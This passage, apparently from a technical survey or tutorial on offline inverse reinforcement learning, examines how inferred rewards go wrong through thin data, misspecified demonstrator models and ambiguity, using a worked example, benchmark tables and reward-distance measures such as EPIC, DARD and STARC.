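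The recovered reward was also sensitive to errors on the anchor action, which in this experiment was "no treatment". A variant that started from the modular solution and learned a correction matched the fully coupled method's average error in the source values, at about 0.083, but its error on the no-treatment action was four times as large. The calculation measures every other reward in a state against that action, so the variant's mean squared reward error was 18.6, compared with 4.8 for the fully coupled method and 5.6 for the modular one.

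## Errors from thin and uneven data

Anchors and extra environments can narrow down the reward, but the calculation still relies on a finite record. Some errors come from noise in the estimated choice probabilities, because each state appears a limited number of times. Others come from a wrong estimate of where actions lead. The hardest errors to detect involve transitions missing from the record, because the reward function still assigns them values and the record contains no data to correct them.

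### Noise in the choice probabilities

Suppose the demonstrator takes an action with probability 0.01 in some state. In 100 visits to that state, we expect to see the action once, but there is a 37% chance of never seeing it and an 18% chance of seeing it twice. Seeing it twice doubles the estimated probability. Doubling or halving the estimate changes its log by log 2 ≈ 0.69, and the inferred reward changes by the same amount if nothing else in the calculation changes. If the action never appears, the estimate is zero and its log is minus infinity.

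After n visits to a state, the log of an action's estimated probability p has a typical error of about √((1 − p)/(np)). For an action with probability 0.5, 100 visits give an error of 0.1. An action with probability 0.01 would need 9,900 visits to reach the same accuracy. A soft-optimal demonstrator rarely takes bad actions, so we can usually tell which actions in a state are bad, but the rewards we infer for the worst ones are the least certain.

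The error also spreads to other steps. With eight trajectories from the running example instead of 800, we would expect four to go through A to x, one through A to y, one through B to y and two through B to z. If by chance one of the first four goes to y instead of x, the Hotz–Miller calculation with the earlier anchors lowers the reward for A → x from 1.39 to 0.41. It also raises the reward for start → A from 0 to 0.69, although the demonstrator still goes to A five times in eight. This happens because the anchor at A is the step to y, and noise in its frequency affects every reward we measure against it. If we had known the reward for A → x and used that step as the anchor instead, the error at start → A would have been only 0.29. An anchor that the demonstrator takes often therefore helps to limit the error.

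### How quickly the noise shrinks

For rewards that are weighted sums of d known features, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove how fast the estimates improve with the number of trajectories, n. One result compares the demonstrator's trajectories with those of the fitted policy, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The gap between this divergence and the lowest value the features allow shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Earlier results for IRL guaranteed only a rate of 1/√n.

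The other result is that the squared error in the reward's feature weights also falls as 1/n, so halving the error takes four times as many trajectories. This assumes that no two sets of weights produce the same behaviour, which excludes the ambiguity from potential shaping. The learner must also be able to compute soft-optimal policies in the true environment, which is possible offline only if its rules are known. The result does not require the data to cover every state or the features to be exactly right.

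The theorem measures an error in the weights by how much it changes behaviour, so the estimate of a weight that barely affects behaviour can still be far off. In a deterministic process with the right features and σ = 1, the variance of an estimated weight is at least 1/(n × the variance of that feature's total across the demonstrator's trajectories). A feature that appears in one trajectory in 1,000 has a variance of about 0.001, so after 1,000 trajectories its estimated weight still has a typical error of at least 1, much like the reward of the rare action above. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that no estimator can beat the 1/n rate in this setting, so a better algorithm would not remove the problem.

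### Errors in the estimated environment

An offline learner who doesn't know the rules must also estimate the transition probabilities. Zeng, Li and colleagues, in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, the paper that introduced offline maximum-likelihood IRL, bound the effect of errors in this estimate. Their algorithm maximises an approximation L̂ to the log-likelihood L of the demonstrator's actions, and the two differ by at most

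|L − L̂| ≤ γC/(1 − γ) · E‖P − P̂‖₁

‖P − P̂‖₁ is the sum of the absolute errors in the next-state probabilities, C is a constant that depends on the size of the values, and E averages over the states and actions that the demonstrator visits. The estimate P̂ therefore has to be accurate only where the demonstrator goes. But with γ = 0.99, the factor γ/(1 − γ) is 99, which greatly magnifies even small errors there.

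This bound limits the error in the likelihood but not in the reward. If P̂ overstates by 1 the average value of the states that an untaken action leads to, the fitted reward for that action has to be too low by γ to keep the action rare. The choice probabilities are then correct, but the reward is wrong and would mislead anyone who later used it with a better model of the environment.

### Sets of rewards instead of one

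One response to missing transitions is to look for every reward that fits the data. In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) do this for processes with finitely many states and a fixed number of steps, H. They assume that the demonstrator is strictly optimal and always takes the same action in a given state at a given step. They use two records, one from the demonstrator and one from a policy that may also try other actions. A reward is feasible if the demonstrator's policy is optimal under it from the start.

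Whether a reward is feasible can depend on where untried actions lead, so even unlimited data can't determine the feasible set. Lazzati and colleagues replace it with two sets that data can determine. The inner set contains the rewards feasible in every environment consistent with the data, and the outer set contains those feasible in at least one. They prove that these sets are the tightest learnable bounds on the true set.

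The PIRLO algorithm estimates both sets conservatively from finite data, so that with high probability the true set lies between them. To check a candidate reward, it computes the highest and lowest Q that each action could have across the plausible environments, then classifies the reward as surely feasible, surely infeasible or undecided. The number of demonstrator trajectories needed doesn't depend on the desired precision ε, because one visit to a state is enough to see what the demonstrator does there. The number needed from the other policy grows as 1/ε², and one term in the bound on that number grows as H⁶, where H is the length of the process.

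Failing this check is much more informative than passing it. Passing is weak evidence for a reward, since a reward of zero everywhere always passes, as does a reward of 0 for the demonstrator's actions and −1 for all others.

Lazzati and colleagues also prove that if the records contain only the demonstrator's actions, every reward in the inner set gives the demonstrator's action at least as high an immediate reward as any alternative in the same state. This is because an untried action might lead to exactly the same next state, and then only the immediate rewards could justify the demonstrator's choice. For example, from a record of people who always go to the dentist, we could never certify a reward under which going is less pleasant than skipping the visit but worth it later.

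If we know where an alternative action leads, and it leads somewhere different, this restriction no longer applies to that action. If the rules are fully known, as in a program that assembles objects from parts, the inner and outer sets both equal the true set. The demonstrator's record may still be thin, but the effects of the other actions are known.

### Lowering the score where data are thin

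Most practical methods return a single reward and guard against extrapolation by scoring unfamiliar transitions low. They differ in where they apply the penalty.

In offline maximum-likelihood IRL, several neural networks predict the next state, each giving a bell curve with covariance Σᵢ(s,a). The penalty U depends on how uncertain these predictions are, and Zeng and colleagues give as an example

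U(s,a) = −maxᵢ ‖Σᵢ(s,a)‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The policy then maximises the discounted sum of r + U plus the entropy bonus. U is large and negative where the predictions are vague, although this can also happen because the outcome really is random.

The penalty U is separate from r. If U is −2 for an action the demonstrator takes, r has to be 2 higher than it would be without the penalty to give that action the same probability. Anyone who exports r without U may therefore get inflated rewards where model uncertainty is highest.

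Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CLARE*, build the caution into the reward itself. Their algorithm raises the reward on recorded transitions and lowers it on transitions that the current policy makes inside the learned model. Each recorded transition has a weight that depends on whether the model's uncertainty there is below a threshold u. Suppose the record has 5,000 transitions from the demonstrator and 5,000 from a weaker policy. The model is uncertain about 1,000 of the demonstrator's transitions and about 1,000 of the others. If an ordinary demonstrator transition has a weight of 1, CLARE's formula gives:

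| Recorded transition | Model certain | Model uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| From the demonstrator | 1.125 | 0 |
| From the weaker policy | 0.125 | 0 |

CLARE takes all the weight from the uncertain demonstrator transitions and spreads it evenly over the 8,000 certain transitions from both sources. A good step can therefore get a low reward because the model predicts its outcome poorly, while a mediocre but predictable step gains reward.

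Researchers usually test these methods on simulated robots in MuJoCo, with data from D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. The table compares scores when the available data are 5,000 transitions from the demonstrator plus transitions from a medium-quality policy. The first column of scores comes from Yue and colleagues and the rest from Zeng and colleagues, who used only the demonstrator's data for behaviour cloning.

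| Task | CLARE, 5,000 medium | CLARE, 1 million medium | Offline maximum-likelihood IRL, 1 million medium | Behaviour cloning | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,135 | 3,015 | 2,453 | 2,801 | 3,512 |
| Walker2d | 3,613 | 237 | 3,989 | 2,329 | 5,384 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,889 | 841 | 7,641 | 4,472 | 12,175 |

CLARE does well with balanced data, but its performance drops sharply on two of the three tasks when medium-quality transitions dominate. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to CLARE matching the behaviour in the whole dataset. CLARE's weighting could explain how this happens. A model trained mostly on medium-quality behaviour may be uncertain about most of the demonstrator's transitions, and CLARE then shifts weight from those to other transitions.

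Better coverage helped offline maximum-likelihood IRL. With a single demonstrator trajectory of 1,000 transitions, its HalfCheetah score rose from 7,690 to 10,812 when the extra data also included a million transitions from an expert-level policy. Behaviour cloning, which didn't have those million transitions, scored 2,799. Baseline scores also vary widely between papers. With 10,000 demonstrator transitions on HalfCheetah, behaviour cloning scored 242 in Yue and colleagues' tests and 4,936 in Zeng and colleagues'.

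*SR-Reward* (Azad, Padar and colleagues, 2025) rewards steps for resembling the recorded demonstrations instead of solving the inverse problem. For each step, a network learns the successor representation, a vector of how much of each feature the demonstrator will go on to encounter, with later encounters discounted. The reward is the norm of this vector. The method also adds random noise to recorded states and actions, and trains the network to give each altered pair a fraction exp(−distance/σ²) of the original reward, where σ here controls how quickly the reward fades with distance.

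The length of the list doesn't necessarily reflect how often the demonstrator makes the step, although Azad and colleagues interpret it that way. If we treat each of the six steps in the running example as a separate feature and don't discount, the exact rewards are 1.30 for start → A, 1.25 for start → B and 1 for each of the last four steps. The demonstrator takes A → x four times as often as A → y, yet both get the same reward. The support for the method comes from experiments, and Azad and colleagues leave the theory to future work.

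The next table shows their results with an offline learner called SparseQL. On the D4RL tasks, a score of 100 is roughly the demonstrator's level. The last two tasks have no recorded rewards to compare with.

| Task | SR-Reward | True reward | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 106.0 | 106.2 | 104.9 |
| Walker2d | 74.5 | 84.0 | 71.4 |
| Opening a door | 104.1 | 78.3 | 76.9 |
| Stacking cubes | 71.0 | – | 51.4 |
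| Turning a faucet | 51.6 | – | 20.3 |

In a separate test with 10 to 500 demonstrations, scores fell with less data whether the learner used SR-Reward or the true reward. Azad and colleagues conclude that the learner had too little data and that the inferred reward was still good. But on HalfCheetah, copying the demonstrations does about as well as learning from the true reward, so a high score there is weak evidence of a good reward. The harder manipulation tasks are better evidence that SR-Reward helps.

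Park (2025), in *BiCQL-ML*, puts the penalty on Q. The method alternates between fitting Q to the current reward and fitting the reward to Q(s,a) − γV(s′). While fitting Q, it adds the average over recorded transitions of

α · (log Σ_b exp Q(s,b) − Q(s,a))

where α sets the strength of the penalty. This lowers Q for actions that are rare in the data, and the reward inherits the change. But the expression in brackets is V − Q, which is −log π_Q(a|s), so minimising the penalty is the same as behaviour cloning on the recorded actions. The rest of the objective only keeps Q and the reward consistent with each other. As with IQ-Learn without its regulariser, nothing then determines the level of Q in each state.

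Park tested BiCQL-ML on four MuJoCo tasks, with one and with ten demonstrator trajectories, and reports learning curves but no table of scores. With one trajectory, BiCQL-ML beat behaviour cloning, *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* and ValueDICE on three tasks, and ValueDICE did slightly better on HalfCheetah. Behaviour cloning failed on all four, but Park's baseline may have been unusually weak, since Li and colleagues found that a small penalty on network weights brings behaviour cloning close to the demonstrator with one trajectory.

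### Bad, or only unseen?

The strength of a missing action as evidence depends on how often its state appears in the data. Suppose a third option had always been available at A in the running example, and the demonstrator never took it in 500 visits. If its probability were above 0.6%, the chance of this would be less than 5%. Its Q is therefore probably at least log(0.8/0.006) ≈ 4.9 below that of x, and it deserves a low score. After a single visit to A, the same reasoning would rule out only probabilities above 95%, and with no visits it would rule out nothing.

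The penalties in CLARE and SR-Reward don't reflect this distinction, because they depend on model uncertainty or distance from the data. Azad and colleagues show that when they train with altered examples, the total reward falls steeply as they add noise to a demonstrator's trajectory. This confirms that the reward detects unfamiliar steps, but not that those steps are bad. Azad and colleagues also warn that rewards may still be inflated well away from the demonstrations, where the training includes no altered examples.

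Control benchmarks hardly measure the drawbacks of this caution. Yue and colleagues found that CLARE generally scored better with a stricter uncertainty threshold, but they tested this on 10,000 transitions from a good demonstrator, where it makes sense to stay close to the data. It also makes sense when a mistake could break a robot or harm a patient.

A program that searches for new molecules or designs has the opposite problem, since the objects it is looking for are not in the record. A penalised reward could rank a promising new step below a mediocre familiar one, and the score wouldn't show which of the two had been tried. The program would need the estimated reward and the amount of evidence behind it as separate numbers, so that it could avoid steps that are probably bad and still use some evaluations on untried steps.

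## Errors from imperfect or misunderstood demonstrators

Even a large and complete record is misleading if the demonstrator didn't choose the way the model assumes. IRL fits a reward to all the behaviour in the record, including slips, habits and choices made out of ignorance.

### Mistakes that look like preferences

Suppose the demonstrator in the running example picks at random one time in five and otherwise picks the best option. Half of the random picks land on the best option, so the demonstrator takes it 90% of the time. The table shows the expected counts in 800 trajectories and the rewards an analyst would infer by assuming a soft-optimal demonstrator and using the correct anchors.

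| Step | Count | True reward | Inferred reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| start → A | 720 | 0 | 2.20 |
| start → B (anchor) | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| A → x | 648 | 1.39 | 2.20 |
| A → y (anchor) | 72 | 0 | 0 |
| B → y (anchor) | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| B → z | 72 | 0.69 | 2.20 |

The odds are 9 to 1 in every state, so every preferred step gets a reward of log 9 ≈ 2.20. Moving to A earns nothing, but it gets the same inferred reward as reaching x. The path through A to y has the same inferred total as the path to z, although z is really worth 0.69 more. If ending at y had been worth 100 units less than ending at x, the record and the inferred rewards would have been the same.

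More data wouldn't reveal the problem, because these rewards fit the record perfectly, but a more restrictive reward formula might. If only A → x and B → z could earn a reward, the two paths to y would have to be equally common, and counts of 72 and 8 rule that out.

Ignorance causes similar errors. A demonstrator at B who doesn't know that z exists will always go to y, and the analyst will conclude that z is terrible.

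Misjudging only the amount of noise does less harm. If the demonstrator's noise level σ is 2 and the analyst assumes 1, every inferred reward in the running example comes out at half its true size. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, point out that this error never changes how the reward ranks policies. The error matters if someone compares the reward with a number in other units, such as the cost of an experiment. It also matters if the noise differs between states or demonstrators, because no single rescaling can then correct the rewards.

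### Can behaviour reveal how rational someone is?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that we can't correct for a demonstrator's faults by inferring them along with the reward from behaviour alone, however much of it we observe. They describe a person as a reward plus a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy and which contains all of the person's skill and biases. The observer knows the policy and the environment perfectly, but has to work out which planner and reward produced the policy.

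Take a demonstrator who always goes through A to x. All of these pairs explain the behaviour:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Chooses the best path | x is the best result |
| Chooses the worst path | x is the worst result |
| Goes to A and then x, whatever the reward | Zero everywhere |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action the demonstrator takes, 0 for all others |

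The planner in the third row would fit the same behaviour with any other reward too, so behaviour alone doesn't rule out any reward. This is worse than the ambiguity from potential shaping, which exists even when the planner is known. Watching the demonstrator in more environments doesn't necessarily help, because a planner can include a fixed response for each of them.

We usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and argue as follows:

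1. Applying a planner to a reward takes very little code, so the policy is at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that produces it.
2. Given the policy, it takes little extra code to write the pairs in the third and fourth rows. They are therefore close to the simplest possible.
3. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes little code, so the second row is about as simple as the first.
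4. The pair we would consider correct is probably more complex, because it has to describe a person's biases in detail.

The last step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a realistic planner would have to reproduce such details. People also disagree about which choices are rational, so choosing a planner requires judgements that the policy doesn't contain.

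This step is open to challenge. A realistic pair may be complex, but human behaviour is complex too, and the pair could still be the shortest program that generates it. The pairs in the third and fourth rows would then be slightly longer, since they have to include the whole policy. The argument also seems to rule out using simplicity to choose between theories in physics, since we could write the entire history of the universe into either the laws of physics or the initial conditions. Yet physicists still use simplicity this way.

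However, this objection doesn't affect the third step. Reversing the signs adds so little code that preferring simplicity can barely favour the true reward over its exact opposite.

In a later post, *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) says the result doesn't justify radical scepticism. An observer needs some assumptions that behaviour can't supply, but perhaps not many. In the optimistic case, a few labelled examples of biases would be enough for an algorithm to learn the rest from psychology papers and fiction. In the pessimistic case, biases and preferences are too entangled for a few labels to separate them. Commenting on the post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. The two have partly different biases, so the differences between them could help identify the biases.

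Ordinary IRL avoids the impossibility result by assuming a planner, usually the soft-optimal rule. This is safest when the demonstrator is a program with known choice probabilities. For human demonstrators, Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn the planner from data, but Skalse and Abate report that this attempt ran into significant practical difficulties.

### How accurate the model has to be

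Any model of human choice will be at least slightly wrong, and a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. For any record of continuous actions, they construct a demonstrator whose choice probabilities almost match the model's in every state, yet the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half the largest possible.

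The construction changes the demonstrator's probabilities only in tiny intervals around the recorded actions. In one example, people with a certain kind of reward favour the actions in such an interval by a factor of a billion. The interval is so narrow that their overall behaviour hardly changes, but the recorded action becomes very strong evidence for that kind of reward. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice because the biases would have to match the particular actions recorded.

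They also prove a more encouraging result. Suppose the log-probability of each action, as a function of the reward parameters θ, curves downward at a rate of at least c. Then

E‖θ̂ − θ‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[KL(π, π̂)]

Here θ̂ is the inferred value, π is the demonstrator's true policy, π̂ is the assumed one, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. Improving the model therefore lowers the limit on the error. For a wrong discount, they bound the divergence by

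2kR|γ̂ − γ| / ((1 − γ̂)(1 − γ))

where k is the number of actions and R is the largest possible reward. With four actions, R = 1, a true discount of 0.9 and an assumed discount of 0.99, this comes to 720. That is far too loose to be a useful guarantee, although the bound does shrink to zero as the two discounts converge.

Skalse and Abate object to measuring error by the distance between parameters, because a tiny reward and its opposite are very close together but rank policies in opposite orders. They also object to Hong and colleagues' assumption that only one reward fits the data best. The results are much worse on Skalse and Abate's own scale of disagreement, where 1 means opposite rankings. If the choice probabilities are even slightly wrong, no continuous model, including the soft-optimal one, can guarantee a disagreement below 1.

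When a demonstrator barely cares about the outcome, a tiny error in the model of its behavior can reverse the inferred preference. If the step from A to x earns 0.01 and the step to y earns nothing, a soft-optimal demonstrator at A chooses x 50.25% of the time. If the step to x earns −0.01 instead, it chooses x 49.75% of the time. Considering only large rewards doesn't solve this, because potential shaping can make the rewards large while the preference stays tiny. But when the demonstrator has strong preferences, as in the original running example, a small error in the choice probabilities has only a small effect on the log odds.

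Skalse and Abate also prove that if the assumed discount is wrong by any amount, we can't guarantee a disagreement below 0.5, the typical disagreement between two unrelated rewards. This is again because we can choose large potentials, and they acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards might help.

Anchors would remove that freedom, but a small error in the discount can still greatly distort the inferred reward over long delays. Suppose the demonstrator chooses a reward of 1 now as often as a prize that arrives 100 steps later, with no choices in between. If their discount is 0.95, the prize must be worth about 169. An analyst who assumes 0.96 would infer a value of about 59.

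A demonstrator may also be wrong about where actions lead. Skalse and Abate give the example of a grid that may be slippery. If it is, trying to move right takes the agent straight right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each outcome then averages 1, and so does a reward of −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. A demonstrator who believes the grid is slippery would behave the same way under both rewards. If the grid isn't slippery, moving right earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

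### Experiments with the wrong model of choice

Hong and colleagues tested how reward errors grow under more natural biases. In their grid tasks, the demonstrator could reach a nearby waypoint worth 1 or a more distant goal whose value the observer had to infer. Some demonstrators underestimated the risk of moving in the wrong direction, and others cared too little about the future. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the observer had to infer the position of the landing pad. Some simulated pilots misjudged the power of their engines, and others hadn't finished training. In every test, small errors in the observer's model of the demonstrator led to small errors in the inferred reward.

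Hong and colleagues also collected Lunar Lander trajectories from ten people, who tended to crash before moving far enough sideways. A model of near-optimal flying therefore gave inaccurate estimates of where they were trying to land. The error in the inferred position shrank as the researchers changed the model step by step from a near-optimal pilot to a copy of the human behaviour.

These results are reassuring, but each task had only one unknown number. If we infer a separate reward for every step, a wrong model can distort the result in many more ways.

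Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated demonstrators with eight kinds of irrationality, including random noise, short-sightedness, optimism and loss aversion. They needed simulation because nobody can check an inferred reward against a real person's true reward. The random environments had ten states and two actions, and the observer had to choose among 64 possible rewards.

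When the observer wrongly assumed that the demonstrator was noisily rational, the observer often gave the true reward a lower probability than before seeing any behaviour. For example, a short-sighted demonstrator may take a small reward nearby because they can't see a larger one further away. The observer then concludes that the distant reward can't be much larger.

Irrational demonstrators could be more informative than rational ones if the observer knew exactly how they were irrational. With 30 recorded steps, this was true at some strength for all eight kinds of irrationality except loss aversion. Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation with four possible rewards, where a blind guess gives the true reward a probability of 25%. The table converts their average log scores into probabilities.

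| How far ahead the driver planned | Probability given to the true reward |
|---|---|
| 3 steps | 50% |
| 5 steps | 44% |
| 7 steps | 25% |

The driver who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four rewards, so the observer learned almost nothing about which one the driver had. The more short-sighted drivers went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged normally. Some biases therefore make behaviour more informative, because they make it change more with the reward.

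The observer needs a precise model of the bias to get the full benefit. But in many cases, an observer that knew the type of bias and misjudged its strength still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. So did an observer that confused two kinds of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a fixed planning horizon. It may therefore be worth modeling the demonstrator's main bias even if we can't measure it accurately.

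### Ranking the trajectories

Another approach is to find out how well each trajectory turned out, so that the inference depends less on why the demonstrator acted. In 2019, Brown and colleagues introduced T-REX, which learns a reward from a ranking of trajectories. If R(τ) is the sum of the inferred rewards along a trajectory τ, the model assumes that

P(τⱼ ranks above τᵢ) = exp R(τⱼ) / (exp R(τᵢ) + exp R(τⱼ))

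Training adjusts the rewards to make the observed ranking as likely as possible, so how often the demonstrator took each path no longer matters. In the example of the demonstrator who picks at random one time in five, the behaviour made the path through A to y look as good as the path to z, but someone who ranked the finished results would put z above y.

If all the comparisons are consistent, larger rewards always fit them better, so the scale of the learned reward depends on when training stops or on a penalty for large rewards. A ranking, like exact scores for finished paths, doesn't determine how to divide each total among the steps. T-REX trains on random excerpts, which gives it more comparisons, but an excerpt from a good trajectory can be worse than one from a poor trajectory.

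Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2025) applied T-REX to offline data in *TROFI*. Their method ranks some of the recorded trajectories, learns a reward for each state, labels the whole dataset with it and then trains a policy on the labelled data. They tested it on twelve D4RL datasets, where a score of 100 is again roughly expert level.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| TROFI, best share of ranked trajectories for each dataset | 84.8 |
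| True reward | 82.7 |
| TROFI, half of the trajectories ranked | 82.3 |
| TROFI, 5% ranked | 80.3 |
| Behaviour cloning | 48.6 |
| The same reward for every step | 36.4 |

Sestini and colleagues report that TROFI beats the true reward overall, but they chose the best of four shares of trajectories to rank separately for each dataset. With the same share for every dataset, TROFI does slightly worse than the true reward. Even so, ranking only 5% of the trajectories works almost as well as having the true reward for every step.

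The rankings came from the true total rewards in the dataset, so they contained no human errors. A person might misjudge close cases or favor an impressive style, and these tests don't measure how much that would matter.

On some datasets, policies trained with TROFI's inferred reward scored much higher than those trained with the true reward, such as 80 to 59 on one Hopper dataset. Sestini and colleagues suggest that the inferred reward can be easier to learn from. On one HalfCheetah dataset, the correlation between the learner's value estimates and the rewards that actually followed was 0.56 with TROFI and 0.14 with the true reward. A high score for the trained policy therefore does not prove that the step rewards are accurate.

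### Learning from failed attempts

A record may also include failed attempts. *TW-CRL* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses these to identify traps, which are states that are hard or impossible to escape. For example, a robot that pushes an object off a table may not be able to get it back.

TW-CRL assumes that a failed trajectory enters a trap at some point and stays there, and that a successful one reaches a goal in the same way. The chance that this has already happened by step t of a trajectory with T steps is approximately

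w(t) = 1 − (1 − (exp(αt) − 1)/(exp(αT) − 1))ᵗ

where α controls how strongly the weight is concentrated near the end. Each state gets a label of w(t) if it is in a successful trajectory and −w(t) if it is in a failed one. A neural network then learns to predict these labels, so a state that appears in both kinds of trajectory gets roughly the average of its labels.

When a task has no clear definition of success, TW-CRL uses a threshold on the total reward. The table shows this threshold applied to the original 800 trajectories of the running example, with α = 1.

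| State | Only x counts as success | x and z count as success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| B | −0.27 | 0.09 |
| x | 1 | 1 |
| y | −1 | −1 |
| z | −1 | 1 |

The threshold determines whether z looks as bad as y or as good as x. The score for A also reflects what usually happens after A, which makes it more like a value than a step reward. The score could help a search program choose between A and B, but it doesn't show the reward for the step into A.

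In a maze with hidden traps and random goals, TW-CRL averaged a return of 201, compared with 114 for GAIL, the next-best method. On a robot object-pushing task, it scored −35, and the next-best method scored −76. It also found shortcuts that were not in the demonstrations. In two trap mazes, leaving out either the successes or the failures slowed learning, as did giving every state in a trajectory the same weight.

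These tests weren't offline. TW-CRL started with successful demonstrations and collected failures as the learner acted, so the learner kept finding the traps its own policy ran into. A fixed record would contain only the demonstrator's failures. The time weighting can also understate early mistakes. If a 60-step trajectory fails because of a mistake at step 10, the states just after the mistake get labels close to zero.

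### Weighting trajectories by their final score

If every trajectory has a final score, we can weight the better ones more heavily and then apply an ordinary IRL method to the weighted data. The simplest version keeps only the trajectories that score above a threshold. A smoother version gives each trajectory a weight that rises with its score, so a poor trajectory still provides some information about the states it visits.

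Weighting trajectories by their scores reduces the influence of mistakes that lead to bad results, but it can also exaggerate preferences. A demonstrator who favours high-scoring results already produces more of them, so the score affects the weighted record twice. Weighting also can't identify a bad step in a trajectory that ended well. When outcomes are random, it gives more weight to lucky trajectories, so a foolish gamble that succeeded can look like a good decision.

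Weighting also reduces the effective sample size, commonly measured as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. If 10 of 1,000 trajectories have a weight of 100 and the rest have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is about 39. Estimates from the weighted record would be roughly as noisy as estimates from 39 equally weighted trajectories, which makes the rewards of rare steps even less certain.

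## Testing an inferred reward

A wrong anchor or a wrong model of the demonstrator can produce a reward that fits the record perfectly. Testing how well the model predicts held-out data, the usual check in machine learning, therefore catches very little here. In the running example, the original reward, the shifted reward and the reward with the wrong anchor at B all give held-out trajectories the same average log-likelihood, about −1.21. The check is still worth running because it can expose a reward formula that is too restrictive or a network that has memorised its training data.

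### Distance from the true reward

In a benchmark, researchers know the true reward and can compare the inferred one with it. Comparing the raw values doesn't work. In the running example, the original and shifted rewards produce the same behaviour, but their correlation across the six steps is −0.10. A useful distance measure has to remove the effects of shaping and scale before comparing the rewards.

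Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced such a distance, called EPIC. It converts each reward r to

C(r)(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + E[γr(s′,b,u) − r(s,b,u) − γr(t,b,u)]

where the action b and the states t and u are independent random draws. Raising the potential Φ(s) lowers the reward of every step out of s by the same amount. It therefore lowers both r(s,a,s′) and the average that the formula subtracts from it, and the two changes cancel. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards over a chosen set of transitions, and the distance is √((1 − ρ)/2). Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, uncorrelated ones about 0.71, and exact opposites 1.

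EPIC's random draws include steps that can't happen, such as moving from z to A in the running example, and it needs a reward for each of them. A hand-written formula may give a sensible value, but a neural network's output for a step unlike anything in its training data is arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduces DARD, a distance that draws the next states from a model of the environment. On a simulated robot arm, a reward learned from step labels trained a policy with a return of 82, and one learned from preferences trained a policy with a return of 33. EPIC put the worse reward closer to the true reward (0.165 against 0.182), while DARD put the better one closer (0.050 against 0.064). Wulfe and colleagues warn that DARD is sensitive to noise when neighbouring steps all have nearly the same reward, as in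 robot tasks with very short time steps.

*STARC* is a family of distances that also removes differences in how a reward is spread over random outcomes. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, give a simple recipe:

1. Pick any fixed policy π and compute its ordinary value V^π, without an entropy bonus, under the reward.
2. Replace the reward with E[r(s,a,s′) + γV^π(s′)] − V^π(s).
3. Divide by the size of the result, for example the square root of the sum of squares.
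4. Measure the distance between the two standardised rewards.

The table applies this to the running example, with a π that chooses each option with equal probability. The last column starts from the reward inferred earlier from the demonstrator who picked at random one time in five.

| Step | Original | Shifted | Both after step 2 | Both after step 3 | Random-picker reward after step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
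| start → A | 0 | 1.61 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| start → B | 0 | 1.10 | −0.17 | −0.15 | −0.41 |
| A → x | 1.39 | −0.22 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| A → y | 0 | −1.61 | −0.69 | −0.62 | −0.41 |
| B → y | 0 | −1.10 | −0.35 | −0.31 | −0.41 |
| B → z | 0.69 | −0.41 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.41 |

The original and shifted rewards are identical after step 2, so the distance between them is 0. If we halve distances so that exact opposites are 1 apart, the random-picker reward is 0.24 from each.

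### What a small distance guarantees

Let J(π) be a policy's expected total under the true reward, and let d be the STARC distance between the true and inferred rewards. If the inferred reward ranks π₂ at least as high as π₁, then

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U · (max J − min J) · d

where U is a constant that doesn't depend on the two rewards. So if the distance is small, switching to a policy that the inferred reward prefers can lose only a small part of the range between the best and worst policies. Skalse and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form, which means that a large distance always allows a large loss for some pair of policies.

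EPIC has a weaker guarantee. The loss from optimising the wrong reward is at most 16K‖r‖ · D/(1 − γ), where D is the EPIC distance, ‖r‖ is the size of the true reward, and K is large if the comparison rarely includes transitions that the optimal policies make. Skalse and colleagues object that ‖r‖ can be very large even when all policies earn almost the same, which makes the bound uninformative. In their test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and actual loss was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD and 0.86 for the comparable version of STARC.

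These numbers come from exact calculations. In larger environments we have to estimate the distances from samples, and the estimates can be poor. On a continuous robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it at 0.90, when the correct value is 0 and opposite rewards are 2 apart. Their estimate for a random reward was 1.38, so the estimates still ranked the rewards sensibly, but their absolute values meant little.

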